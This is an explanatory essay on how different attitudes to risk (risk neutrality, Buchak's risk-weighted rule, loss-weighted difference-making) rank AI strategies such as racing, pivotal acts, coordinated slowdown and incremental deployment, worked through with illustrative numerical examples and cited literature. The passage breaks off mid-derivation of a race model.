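# How attitudes to risk change the choice between racing, pivotal acts, slowing down and incremental deployment of AI

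## The strategies and the three attitudes to risk

An attitude to risk is a way of weighing the average result of a choice against the range of its possible results. Economists and philosophers have developed the theory mostly by studying bets, insurance and charitable gifts, but it also applies to the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), meaning systems that could match or outdo people at most intellectual work. Many of the people who build such systems expect great benefits from them but also fear that one may escape human control or give its owner power that nobody can check. Companies and governments can respond with different strategies, some of which depend far more than others on a single event going well. Two people could agree on every probability, and on how good or bad each possible future would be, and still disagree about which strategy to follow because their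 attitudes to risk differ.

### Five strategies and a baseline

A company or state races for a decisive lead when it develops AI as fast as possible to gain an advantage that rivals cannot undo.

In a pivotal act, one group uses advanced AI for one large action meant to end the danger that others build unsafe AI. The AI researcher Andrew Critch opposes the idea. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, he writes that its supporters want to enable a team with a safe artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with roughly the breadth of human ability) to shut down all other AGI projects by force, though perhaps without violence.

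Early deployment means putting a powerful system into wide use immediately, even though waiting would make it safer. The argument for it is that delay also causes harm, such as the deaths of people whom new medicines might have saved.

A coordinated slowdown is an agreement among the leading developers or states to advance more slowly or to pause. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing view among American developers that the pace of AI development may soon require one, and that no laboratory can realistically slow down alone. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". It asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to set the pace (Fortune, 2026). The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination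 to pace automated research* points out that the statement calls for neither a stop nor a pause.

Under incremental deployment, a developer releases systems in small steps, and tests and corrects them between the steps.

Finally, an actor can stand aside. What happens then is the baseline for measuring the difference an action makes. In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) measure this difference as how much better the outcome is than if the agent had done nothing. They accept the notion of "doing nothing" for the sake of argument, but leave open whether its meaning is always clear. This doubt matters in practice for an AI company, because closing a laboratory is also an action. If a laboratory stands aside, its rivals may still build a safe system or a dangerous one, so the baseline is itself a gamble.

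The race, the pivotal act and early deployment are high-variance strategies, meaning that each could easily end far from its average result. Doody's *Risk-Taking and Tie-Breaking* defines variance in the standard way, as the probability-weighted average of the squared distances between the possible results and their average. The outcome of these strategies depends heavily on whether one powerful system does what its makers intend the first time, and a failure could be too large or too fast to repair. A slowdown and incremental deployment are low-variance strategies because they involve many smaller decisions, and people can revise later ones when an earlier one has gone wrong. However, some of the best results may come late or never. Critch draws a similar contrast in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, arguing that a change of course by many institutions together requires more coordination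 than a single act but may involve "less extreme risk-taking".

These labels rest on reasoning, because there is no record of past AI races from which to compute a variance. A slowdown could also collapse halfway and end in a race. A high-variance strategy may have a higher or lower average outcome than a lower-variance one.

### Risk neutrality

A risk-neutral person ranks options by their expected value and by nothing else. To find it, she multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the products:

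EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

*How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, a report by Rethink Priorities, a research group that compares charitable causes, opens with a choice between two options. Option A has a 99% chance of saving ten people. Option B has a 1% chance of saving 1,200 people and otherwise saves nobody. The expected values are 9.9 and 12 lives, so a risk-neutral person chooses B, although she will almost certainly save no one. She would also choose B if it offered a one in a hundred billion chance of saving 1.2 trillion people, because the expected value would still be 12 lives.

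A risk-neutral person may still reject a race outright. She counts human extinction at its full value, and if that value is low enough, a small chance of extinction outweighs a large chance of an ordinary gain. She doesn't mark an option down only because its possible outcomes vary widely.

### Aversion to bad outcomes

Someone with outcome risk aversion gives extra weight to the worse ways the world could turn out, regardless of who causes them. For example, she would choose a sure 50 over a fair coin toss that pays 0 or 100, even though both average 50. There are two standard explanations for this preference.

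The older account attributes her aversion to the shape of her utility function, which converts an amount of something into how much that amount matters to her. If the function is concave, it flattens as the amounts grow, so the first 50 matters more than the second. For example, if her utility is the square root of the amount, the sure 50 has a utility of √50, or about 7.07, while the coin has an expected utility of ½·√0 + ½·√100 = 5. Since 5 is the square root of 25, she would swap the coin for any sure amount above 25.

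The philosopher Lara Buchak thinks that this account fits some people and misdescribes others. In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, she imagines Alice, who needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little else to buy, and Bob, who would enjoy the second $50 just as much as the first but would rather have a guaranteed $50 than risk ending up with nothing. Both refuse the coin flip. A concave function expresses Alice's reason well, since she has little use for more than $50, but Bob objects to how the gamble as a whole spreads the possible outcomes.

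For people like Bob, Buchak proposes risk-weighted expected utility. One starts from the value of the worst outcome, since the gamble will yield at least that. Then one climbs through the outcomes in order, and at each step adds the size of the step multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of getting at least that much:

REU = v₁ + r(probability of at least v₂) × (v₂ − v₁) + r(probability of at least v₃) × (v₃ − v₂) + …

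The risk function r turns probabilities into weights. It never decreases, and r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. With r(p) = p, the formula gives the ordinary expected value. With r(p) = p², Buchak's example, any chance of doing better than the worst case gets less weight than its probability. The coin toss is then worth 0 + (½)² × 100 = 25.

That is the same 25 as before, by a different route. Here each unit of money counts as much as the last, and the whole discount comes from the weights, which are one quarter for the better half of the outcomes and three quarters for the worse half. For a sense of how strong an aversion this is, Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*, reports that Buchak would accept a ratio of five to one as not unreasonable but close to the limit. (Whether one may, or even must, be risk-averse on behalf of other people is a separate dispute.)

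With more outcomes, the calculation has more steps but is otherwise the same. In *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, Buchak (2023) values a day at the beach at 2 if the weather is cold, 3 if it is warm and 6 if it is hot, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. The expected value is 4. The risk-weighted value is 2 + (0.8² × 1) + (0.4² × 3) = 3.12, where 0.8 is the chance of at least warm weather, 0.4 is the chance of hot weather, and 1 and 3 are the gains over the next-worst outcome.

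Both accounts can put the same price on a coin toss, but the first cannot explain a puzzle from the economist Maurice Allais, which is Buchak's main evidence for the second. Most people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Most people also prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. If the utility of nothing is zero, the first preference requires that 0.10 × u($5m) exceed 0.11 × u($1m). The second preference requires the reverse, once 0.89 × u($1m) is subtracted from both sides. So no utility function, however concave, fits both. Under r(p) = p², the two preferences are compatible whenever $5 million is worth between 1.21 and 2.99 times as much to the chooser as $1 million, because the step from 99% to certainty carries far more weight than the step from 10% to 11%.

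Not everyone accepts the conclusion. Pettigrew (2020), in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, defends the orthodox theory and argues that it can accommodate every preference Buchak's can. Doody finds an oddity in the rule, which can be shown with two bets. One pays 4 with probability ¼ and otherwise 2, and the other pays 3 with probability ¾ and otherwise 1. With r(p) = p², each is worth 2.125. Someone who cannot choose between two equally good bets might sensibly toss a coin to decide, but under the rule the toss lowers the value to about 2.03, even though the average and variance are unchanged. Doody concludes that the rule sometimes undervalues gambles, which is a reason not to rely on its exact numbers.

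The difference between the two forms of outcome risk aversion can matter for choices about AI. Suppose someone holds that a future with twice as many happy lives is exactly twice as good. Her utility function is linear, so if a concave utility function were the only source of risk aversion, she would have to accept any bet on a vast future with a high enough expected value. Under Buchak's rule, she can decline such a bet without changing how she values lives.

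### Aversion to one's own action failing or doing harm

Difference-making risk aversion is directed at something else. A person with this attitude gives extra weight to the chance that her own action achieves nothing or makes things worse than the baseline. In each possible state of the world she subtracts the baseline from the outcome, applies a concave function f to the result, and takes the expected value:

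p₁ × f(outcome₁ − baseline₁) + p₂ × f(outcome₂ − baseline₂) + …

The simplest such function has a kink at zero. It counts gains once and losses λ times, so f(d) = d when the difference d is positive and f(d) = λd when it is negative, where λ is the loss weight. At λ = 1 the person is neutral, and at λ = 2 one death she causes cancels out two lives she saves.

In an example from Rethink Priorities, the third choice alongside options A and B is option C, which has an estimated 3% chance of saving 1,200 people and an estimated 1% chance of causing 1,800 deaths. With a loss weight of λ, option C is worth 0.03 × 1,200 − λ × 0.01 × 1,800, or 36 − 18λ. At λ = 1 it is worth 18 lives, the most of the three. At λ = 1.5 it is worth 9, less than the 9.9 of the near-certain small rescue. At λ = 2 it is worth 0, the same as doing nothing.

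Option B keeps its value of 12 at every loss weight, because a loss weight penalises only harm, and option B can fail but cannot hurt anyone. Representing a dislike of probably achieving nothing requires a function that also flattens as gains grow. With a square root, option A scores 0.99 × √10, or about 3.1, and option B scores 0.01 × √1,200, or about 0.35, so the near-certain rescue scores far higher. Greaves and colleagues assume a strict aversion of that kind. The loss weight is cruder but much easier to calculate with, and the possible harms from AI are large enough for it to matter a good deal.

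An aversion to bad outcomes is different from an aversion to doing harm, though the two are easily confused. In an example with invented figures, twenty walkers are stuck on a mountain ridge for the night, with an even chance of a storm. A volunteer can do nothing, carry down the two weakest, who would otherwise die whatever the weather, or lead the whole party down in the dark. The descent is dangerous, so in calm weather more walkers would die going down than waiting.

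| Option | Survivors if storm | Survivors if calm | Average survivors | Difference from standing aside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand aside | 2 | 12 | 7 | none |
| Carry two down | 4 | 14 | 9 | +2 in either case |
| Lead everyone down | 9 | 9 | 9 | +7 if storm, −3 if calm |

A risk-neutral volunteer is indifferent between the two rescues, because both leave nine people alive on average. A volunteer who is averse to bad outcomes but weighs harm and benefit equally leads everyone down, since that removes the chance of only four survivors. Under Buchak's rule with r(p) = p², nine certain survivors beat a gamble worth 4 + (½)² × 10 = 6.5. A volunteer who values every life equally and has no aversion to bad outcomes, but has a loss weight of 2, makes the opposite choice. Leading everyone down makes the number of survivors certain but her own contribution to it very uncertain, so it scores only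 ½ × 7 − ½ × 2 × 3 = 0.5. Carrying two down scores 2, so she does that and leaves the others where they are.

The disagreement arises only because the number of survivors without her help depends on the weather. If that number were certain, a given difference would always lead to the same outcome, and a loss weight would be just another concave function of outcomes, with its kink at the baseline. Buchak similarly observes that a donor who cares about making the most difference with her own money in effect treats the status quo as having no risks of its own. Nobody thinks the status quo is free of risk when several companies and states are developing advanced AI.

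A reply to Critch, published with *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, draws the same distinction for pivotal acts. A choice can be "safer" because it is less likely to cause a bad outcome itself, or because a bad outcome from any cause is less likely to follow it. Its example is the American regulator's ban on Covid-19 tests early in the pandemic, which reduced the harm that faulty tests could do but led to far more harm from the lack of testing. The reply expresses mild scepticism that a general refusal to attempt pivotal acts would make humanity safer even from the projects that refuse, and much stronger scepticism that it would make humanity safer from harm in general.

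### Stochastic dominance

Some comparisons do not depend on how much anyone minds bad outcomes. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value, and more likely to reach some level. Suppose that a storm and calm weather are equally likely. A third rescue would leave fifteen walkers alive in a storm and four in calm weather, while carrying two down would leave four alive in a storm and fourteen in calm weather. Both plans are certain to leave at least four alive and have an even chance of leaving at least fourteen, but only the third rescue could leave fifteen. It therefore dominates, even though ten more people die under it if the night is calm, because dominance depends only on how likely each level of value is, not on which weather produces it.

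A risk-neutral person will always choose the dominating option. So will anyone whose utility rises with the number of survivors, however concave the function, and anyone who follows Buchak's rule with a risk function that keeps rising. Difference-making risk aversion is the exception. A volunteer with this attitude and a loss weight of 2 would still carry two people down, and Greaves and colleagues use examples like this as part of their case against the attitude.

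Dominance seldom settles the choice between a high-variance strategy and a low-variance one. If a race offers a higher chance of the very best futures but also a higher chance of the very bad ones, neither strategy dominates, and the choice depends on the attitude to risk.

### Pessimism and ambiguity

People also use "caution" to mean pessimistic estimates or a dislike of unknown probabilities, neither of which is an attitude to risk in any of these senses. Suppose three people each turn down a gamble between 0 and 100 for a sure 45. The first is risk-neutral but thinks the chance of the 100 is only 30%, so she values the gamble at 30. The second accepts that the chance is one half, applies r(p) = p² to it, and values the gamble at 25. The third can only place the chance between 30% and 70%, so the expected value is between 30 and 70. He puts three quarters of the weight on the low end and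 values the gamble at 40.

The third person is ambiguity-averse and uses a rule called α-maximin, which Buchak explains in her article on charitable giving. In this rule, α is the weight on the most favourable expected value. Any α below one half expresses aversion to ambiguity, and his is one quarter. Buchak treats attitudes to risk and to ambiguity as independent, so a person may have any combination of the two. In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, she also writes that the risk function does not measure how strongly someone believes that things will go well or badly for them.

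The three people differ in how they respond to evidence. If they all learn that the chance is exactly one half, the pessimist and the ambiguity-averse man accept the gamble, which is now worth 50 to each of them. The risk-averse person still declines, though she isn't mistaken about the facts. Similarly, someone who opposes early deployment of AI because she puts the chance of catastrophe at 30% may be risk-neutral, and good evidence that the true figure is far lower could change her mind. A risk-averse opponent might accept the lower figure and still object.

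## One numerical example ranked three ways

In this example, an AI company can race for a decisive lead, attempt a pivotal act, join a coordinated slowdown, deploy incrementally or stand aside. Only three futures are possible: a catastrophe with a value of 0, a middling future with a value of 50 and a very good future with a value of 100. In the middling future, people might keep control of AI but miss most of the benefits they had hoped for. The probabilities are invented for illustration and are not estimates.

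| Strategy | Catastrophe (0) | Middling future (50) | Very good future (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand aside | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Race | 45% | 0% | 55% |
| Pivotal act | 52% | 0% | 48% |
| Slowdown | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Incremental deployment | 36% | 44% | 20% |

The example omits early deployment because the case for it depends on how long people wait, and the example has no dates. The figures for the slowdown assume that the agreement will be reached if the company backs it, though a single company normally can't guarantee that.

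### The risk-neutral order

The slowdown has an expected value of 0.1 × 0 + 0.8 × 50 + 0.1 × 100 = 50. The expected values of the other options are 55 for the race, 48 for the pivotal act, 42 for incremental deployment and 40 for standing aside. So a risk-neutral company races, even though racing is more likely than standing aside to end in catastrophe.

The race beats the slowdown only narrowly. If five percentage points of the race's probability moved from the very good future to catastrophe, the two would tie at an expected value of 50. They would also tie, at 55, if the middling future were worth 56.25 instead of 50, so a risk-neutral person who values that future even slightly above 56.25 would prefer the slowdown.

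In two of the ten pairwise comparisons, one strategy stochastically dominates the other, so the ranking stays the same whatever the attitude to outcomes. The race dominates the pivotal act because it has a 55% chance of reaching 50 or more and the same chance of reaching 100, while the pivotal act has a 48% chance of each. Incremental deployment dominates standing aside because it has a 64% chance of reaching at least 50, against 60%, and an equal chance of reaching 100. The rankings in the other eight comparisons can change with the attitude to outcomes.

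### Aversion to bad outcomes

Let x be the utility of the middling future, on a scale where catastrophe is 0 and the very good future is 1. Under risk neutrality x is 0.5, and a concave utility function raises it. Someone would give up a certain middling future for a gamble between the very good future and catastrophe only if the chance of catastrophe were below 1 − x. At x = 0.9, for example, they would refuse any such gamble with more than a 10% chance of catastrophe.

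The expected utilities are then:

- race: 0.55
- pivotal act: 0.48
- slowdown: 0.1 + 0.8x
- incremental deployment: 0.2 + 0.44x
- standing aside: 0.2 + 0.4x

The race and the pivotal act never lead to the middling future, so their scores stay constant while the other three rise with x. The slowdown rises fastest and passes the race at x = 0.45/0.8 = 0.5625. This takes very little risk aversion, since at that point she would still give up a sure middling future for a gamble with an almost 44% chance of catastrophe. Incremental deployment passes the pivotal act at about 0.64 and the race at 0.35/0.44, or about 0.80. Standing aside passes the pivotal act at 0.7 and the race at 0.35/0.4 = 0.875.

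A square-root utility function puts x at about 0.71, which ranks the slowdown first and the race second. At x = 0.9 the company prefers standing aside to racing, and the full order is slowdown (0.82), incremental deployment (0.60), standing aside (0.56), race (0.55) and pivotal act (0.48).

A risk-neutral person could rank the five strategies in the same order as the risk-averse person if she valued catastrophe at −400 and the other two futures still at 50 and 100. The middling future would then be 450 points above catastrophe and the very good one 500, a ratio of 0.9. Someone who saw only her choices could not tell whether she dislikes risk or thinks catastrophe is much worse than the first set of values implied.

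### The same choice under Buchak's rule

Risk-weighted expected utility can be applied without changing the values, so a middling future is still worth half as much as a very good one. The slowdown has a 0.9 chance of at least a middling future and a 0.1 chance of a very good one, so with r(p) = p² it is worth 0.9² × 0.5 + 0.1² × 0.5 = 0.41. The race is worth 0.55², or 0.30, and the pivotal act 0.48², or 0.23. Incremental deployment is worth 0.22 and standing aside 0.20.

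So the slowdown again overtakes the race, but nothing else changes places. Incremental deployment and standing aside are still at the bottom, whereas at x = 0.9 they were second and third. The reason is easier to see with the method of calculation that Easwaran (2026) recommends in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*. Each outcome gets its own weight, equal to the amount r rises when that outcome's probability is added to the probability of everything better, so there is no need to start from the worst outcome and work up.

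| Strategy | Weight on catastrophe | Weight on middling | Weight on very good | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowdown | 0.19 | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Race | 0.70 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Pivotal act | 0.77 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Incremental deployment | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| Stand aside | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

The rule gives incremental deployment's 20% chance of a very good future a weight of only 4%, while the race's 55% chance keeps a weight of 30%. Small chances of the best outcome lose most of their weight under this rule, and incremental deployment and standing aside both get a good part of their value from such a chance. The slowdown also loses almost all the weight on its best outcome, but that outcome added little to its value in the first place.

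Stronger aversion eventually gives the other order. With r(p) = pᵏ, the slowdown ranks above the race once k exceeds about 1.3, incremental deployment does so above about 4.5, and standing aside above about 8. At k = 4.5, the worse half of a coin toss counts about 22 times as much as the better half, far above the five-to-one ratio that Buchak reportedly treats as near the limit of reasonable aversion. Within that limit, and if the middling future is worth exactly half as much as the best, her rule can rank the slowdown above the race but never ranks incremental deployment above it.

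The two kinds of outcome risk aversion can also be combined. If r(p) = p² and x varies too, the slowdown passes the race at x = 0.37, incremental deployment passes it at 0.71 and standing aside passes it at 0.82. All three crossing points are lower than under expected utility, because the risk function already shifts the ranking away from the race.

Maximin, which Buchak treats as the extreme case of her own rule, ranks strategies only by their worst possible outcome. All five strategies tie under maximin because each can end in catastrophe. Easwaran constructs a rule that can give the worst outcome infinite weight and still respect stochastic dominance. Such a rule would at least rank the race above the pivotal act, and incremental deployment above standing aside.

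### The difference the company makes

The outcome probabilities in the first table aren't enough to score the strategies by difference-making, because they don't show how often each outcome of a strategy would coincide with each outcome of standing aside. A company whose race ends in catastrophe has done no harm if standing aside would have led to catastrophe anyway, but a great deal if standing aside would have led to a very good future.

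Assume first that the result of racing is independent of the result of standing aside. The chance of each combination is then the product of the two separate chances:

| If the company had stood aside | Race ends very well (55%) | Race ends in catastrophe (45%) |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe (40%) | +100, chance 22% | 0, chance 18% |
| Middling future (40%) | +50, chance 22% | −50, chance 18% |
| Very good future (20%) | 0, chance 11% | −100, chance 9% |

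The expected gain is 0.22 × 100 + 0.22 × 50 = 33. The expected loss is 0.18 × 50 + 0.09 × 100 = 18. With a loss weight of 1, the race scores 15, which is its expected value of 55 minus the baseline's 40. With a loss weight of 2, it scores 33 − 36 = −3, which is worse than standing aside.

The same calculation gives the slowdown an expected gain of 22 and an expected loss of 12, so it scores −2. The pivotal act has an expected gain of 28.8 and an expected loss of 20.8, so it scores −12.8. The slowdown scores below zero even though it cuts the chance of catastrophe from 40% to 10%. Most of its expected loss comes from the 16% chance that it produces a middling future where standing aside would have produced a very good one. Someone with this attitude counts that as harm done by the company.

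For incremental deployment, suppose instead that testing and correction turn a catastrophe into a middling future in 4% of cases and change nothing else. The expected gain is then 0.04 × 50 = 2 and the expected loss is zero, so the score is +2 at any loss weight. At λ = 2, incremental deployment ranks first despite having the second-lowest expected value, followed by standing aside, slowdown, race and pivotal act.

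A loss weight (λ) of 2 is close to what researchers find when they measure how people choose. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) pooled 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean of 1.955, with a 95% interval from 1.820 to 2.102. These estimates don't show whether an AI company ought to choose in the same way. Incremental deployment ranks above the race once λ exceeds 1.72, so it is first across the whole interval. The scores for the race and the slowdown both fall to zero at λ = 1.83, near the interval's lower end, and the score for the pivotal act does so at 1.38.

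### Good and bad cases that coincide

Assuming independence is convenient but often implausible, because the difficulty of making advanced AI safe may affect every developer in much the same way. If safety is easy to achieve, the company's race probably ends well, and so would its rivals' work if the company stood aside. If it is very hard, both probably end badly.

In the extreme case, each strategy does badly in the worlds that would turn out worst if the company stood aside, and well in those that would turn out best. If it stands aside, the worst 40% of worlds end in catastrophe, the next 40% in a middling future and the best 20% in a very good one. The race fails in the worst 45% of these worlds and succeeds in the other 55%. It makes no difference in the worst 40%, which end in catastrophe either way, or in the best 20%, which turn out very well either way. It turns a middling future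 into a catastrophe in the 5% just above the worst 40%, and into a very good future in the 35% above that.

The expected gain is now 0.35 × 50 = 17.5 and the expected loss is 0.05 × 50 = 2.5. At λ = 2, racing scores 17.5 − (2 × 2.5) = +12.5, which moves it from fourth place to first even though no outcome probability has changed.

| Strategy | Average difference | Expected loss if independent | Score at λ = 2 | Expected loss if lined up | Score at λ = 2 |
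|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | +15 | 18 | −3 | 2.5 | +12.5 |
| Slowdown | +10 | 12 | −2 | 5 | +5 |
| Pivotal act | +8 | 20.8 | −12.8 | 6 | +2 |
| Incremental deployment | +2 | 0 (by assumption) | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| Stand aside | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scores move because a loss weight depends on something that an average hides. Expected gain minus λ times expected loss can also be written as

score = average difference − (λ − 1) × expected loss

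The average difference depends only on the outcome probabilities, so for the race it is 15 however its results combine with the baseline. The expected loss depends on how often the race fails in a world that would otherwise have gone well. The race leaves the world worse off than standing aside 27% of the time if the results are independent, but 5% of the time if they line up, because most of its failures then happen in worlds that were already lost. It also rescues fewer worlds when the results line up, but this doesn't offset the smaller loss because the loss weight adds a penalty for harm and no bonus for rescues.

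Economists have studied the same problem in people who judge results against an uncertain reference point. De Giorgi and Post (2007), in *Loss Aversion with a State-dependent Reference Point*, use the example of a fund manager whose benchmark is a share index. If she copies the index exactly, she can never fall behind it, however much it swings. They prove that, when gains and losses are otherwise valued linearly, an option whose results are positively associated with the reference point scores at least as high as it would if they were independent, and no higher if the association is negative.

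A negative association is possible for AI as well. Perhaps in some worlds the company's rivals would cooperate if it held back, and racing would wreck that cooperation, while in others the rivals are reckless and racing forestalls them. In the extreme case, the race succeeds in the worlds where standing aside would have gone worst. The race then has an expected gain of 47.5, an expected loss of 32.5 and a score of −17.5. So with the same outcome probabilities and loss weight, the race can score anything from −17.5 to +12.5. Anyone who uses such a score to argue for or against racing needs a view about what makes the baseline good or bad, which a forecast of outcomes doesn't provide.

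Incremental deployment also ranks first only under an assumption of this kind. If its results were independent of the baseline, as the race's are, its expected gain would be 20.8 and its expected loss 18.8. At λ = 2 it would score −16.8 and come last. Even standing aside would score −20 if we compared it with an independent copy of itself. De Giorgi and Post object to such comparisons because they produce losses that cannot happen.

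Pagel's *Prospective Gain-Loss Utility* gives an example similar to the incremental case. Someone unexpectedly learns that she will be able to consume one unit more next year, whatever else happens. If she compares every possible new outcome with every possible old one, she counts losses that come only from her existing uncertainty about next year. If she instead compares each percentile of the new distribution with the same percentile of the old one, she finds a gain of one unit. The lined-up scores use this percentile method. It gives a sensible answer for a sure improvement on an uncertain background, but it isn't suitable for every strategy, because it would hide the harm done by a race that wrecked a workable peace.

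Greaves and colleagues count this dependence on the baseline against difference-making risk aversion, since it can lead someone to turn down a dominating option, as the volunteer on the ridge did. The same conflict can arise among the five strategies. If the results of incremental deployment were independent of the baseline, a company with a loss weight of 2 would stand aside, even though incremental deployment stochastically dominates standing aside.

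Defenders of the attitude can reply that they care about what they do to the world as well as how it turns out, but they then have to accept that they will sometimes choose worse prospects for everyone.

A company that cares about making a difference may still rank the options in the risk-neutral order, depending on what it counts as a difference. Rethink Priorities asks whether a project that reduces existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster) is valuable only if it averts a catastrophe that would have occurred, or already because it makes one less likely. If changes in the odds count, the race makes a certain difference of +15, the slowdown +10 and the pivotal act +8. None of these is a loss, so adding a loss weight doesn't change the order. The differences become uncertain only if the company doubts the probabilities themselves. If only averted catastrophes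 count, a small amount of risk aversion is enough to put the riskier existential-risk projects in Rethink Priorities' models below doing nothing, while the more conservative projects withstand a little more.

### When only survival matters

Many arguments about AI mention just two outcomes, survival and extinction. In that case outcome risk aversion cannot change the order of any strategies.

The proof is short. Let s be the probability of survival under some strategy, and let survival have a higher utility than extinction. The expected utility is

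u(extinction) + s × [u(survival) − u(extinction)]

and the risk-weighted expected utility is

u(extinction) + r(s) × [u(survival) − u(extinction)]

The bracket is positive and the same for every strategy, and r(s) rises whenever s rises, so both formulas rank strategies by s alone. A concave utility function can change the size of the bracket but not the ranking, because with only two outcomes there is no intermediate one whose relative utility it could raise.

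The result also covers attitudes that fit neither formula. When there are only two outcomes, an option with a higher chance of survival stochastically dominates one with a lower chance, so anyone whose attitude to risk respects dominance must prefer it. Maximin is a partial exception because it ranks all chances of survival short of certainty equally, but it never ranks a lower chance above a higher one. A risk-averse person may value a 55% chance of survival much less than a risk-neutral person does, but she will still choose it over a 48% chance, which is why the race stayed ahead of the pivotal act at every value of x.

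Outcome risk aversion can therefore change the ranking of strategies only if a third outcome matters, such as a middling future, a future worse than extinction, or survival with a loss that people care about, like the deaths of patients waiting for a cure. If someone says she opposes a race because she is risk-averse, but describes only survival and extinction, she has not yet given a reason. If she believes that racing lowers the chance of survival, a risk-neutral person who shares that belief would oppose it too.

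The proof doesn't apply to difference-making risk aversion, which doesn't respect dominance. In this example, the baseline chance of survival is 60%, and survival scores 100 and extinction 0. One strategy raises the chance to 64% and never turns survival into extinction. Another raises it to 70%, but whether humanity survives under it is independent of whether humanity would have survived under the baseline. The first strategy scores +4 at any loss weight. The second has an expected gain of 0.7 × 0.4 × 100 = 28 and an expected loss of 0.3 × 0.6 × 100 = 18. With a loss weight of λ = 2, it scores 28 − 2 × 18 = −8, so a person with that loss weight chooses the first strategy even though it gives a lower chance of survival.

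Reducing everything to two outcomes also involves an unstated decision about whether the middling future counts as a success or a failure. If it counts as a success equal to any other survival, the chances of success are 90% for the slowdown, 64% for incremental deployment, 60% for standing aside, 55% for the race and 48% for the pivotal act. If it counts as a failure no better than extinction, because it is permanently disappointing, they are 55% for the race, 48% for the pivotal act, 20% for both incremental deployment and standing aside, and 10% for the slowdown. So of two people with the same attitude to risk, who each want only to maximise the chance of avoiding disaster, one could rank the slowdown first and the other could rank it last.

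## Racing for a decisive lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known argument for racing in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost every intellectual task, to give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage. He thought that China could still catch up, and that the survival of the free world therefore depended on who built superintelligence first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) oppose the race in *Against racing to AGI* but think he captures the essence of the case for it.

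American officials have made similar arguments. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The government's 2025 AI Action Plan calls it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump from September 2026: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

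According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, the case for racing rests on four premises: AGI is feasible soon, whoever controls it first gains a decisive lead, a country's security depends on who gains that lead, and at least one rival is racing or soon will be. Advocates add that a race would bring cures and economic growth sooner, and that safety researchers need advanced systems to study and to help with their work. These advocates also expect AI to speed up AI research, so a small lead could quickly become a large one.

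Advocates of racing think the best outcome is that their own side controls a superintelligence and its rivals have none, and the worst is that a hostile government alone has one. They often grant that the system might escape control, but they treat this as a problem that the leading side can solve if it is careful.

Whether to race then depends largely on how human extinction compares with domination by an enemy. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) cites the physicist Arthur Compton, who said of the first atomic test that slavery under the Nazis would be better than a chance of ending humanity. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, worry that officials could reason the other way, as in the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", and tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI.

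Katzke and Futerman give an example of why a government might race even though it takes the risk of extinction seriously. The United States is about to build a superintelligence and thinks it has a 90% chance of keeping control of it. If it holds back, it thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one and then either lose control of it or gain a decisive military advantage. A government that cares above all about its own survival counts those two results as equally bad. It therefore builds, because a 10% chance of disaster is better than a 20% chance.

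This government recognises only two outcomes, so no degree of outcome risk aversion can change its choice, but a loss weight can. If the two dangers are independent, building averts a disaster 18% of the time (0.9 × 0.2) and causes one that would not otherwise have happened 8% of the time (0.1 × 0.8). With a loss weight above 2.25 (18/8), the government would hold back, even though that doubles the chance of disaster.

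The choice looks different to a government that thinks domination is bad but extinction is worse. Suppose, for illustration, that China would also have a 10% chance of losing control. Holding back then means an 80% chance of security, an 18% chance of domination and a 2% chance of extinction. If extinction is worth 0, security 1 and domination y, racing is worth 0.9 and holding back 0.8 + 0.18y. A risk-neutral government holds back if y is above about 0.56. The threshold is 0.53 under Buchak's rule with r(p) = p², and 0.31 with a square-root utility function. A government using any of these three methods therefore races if y is below 0.31 and holds back if y is above 0.56.

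### How teams trade safety for speed

In a race, the risk of losing control depends on how many precautions the developers skip, so it isn't fixed at 10% as the example assumes. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the first formal model of how developers in a race choose their level of precaution.

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care which team succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

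Suppose that no team knows any capability, including its own. They all choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning, when a rival would otherwise have won, is worth s × e to it, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The expected cost is ε/n, because the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway and would now win with a less safe AI. Gain and cost balance at

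s = μ/(en)

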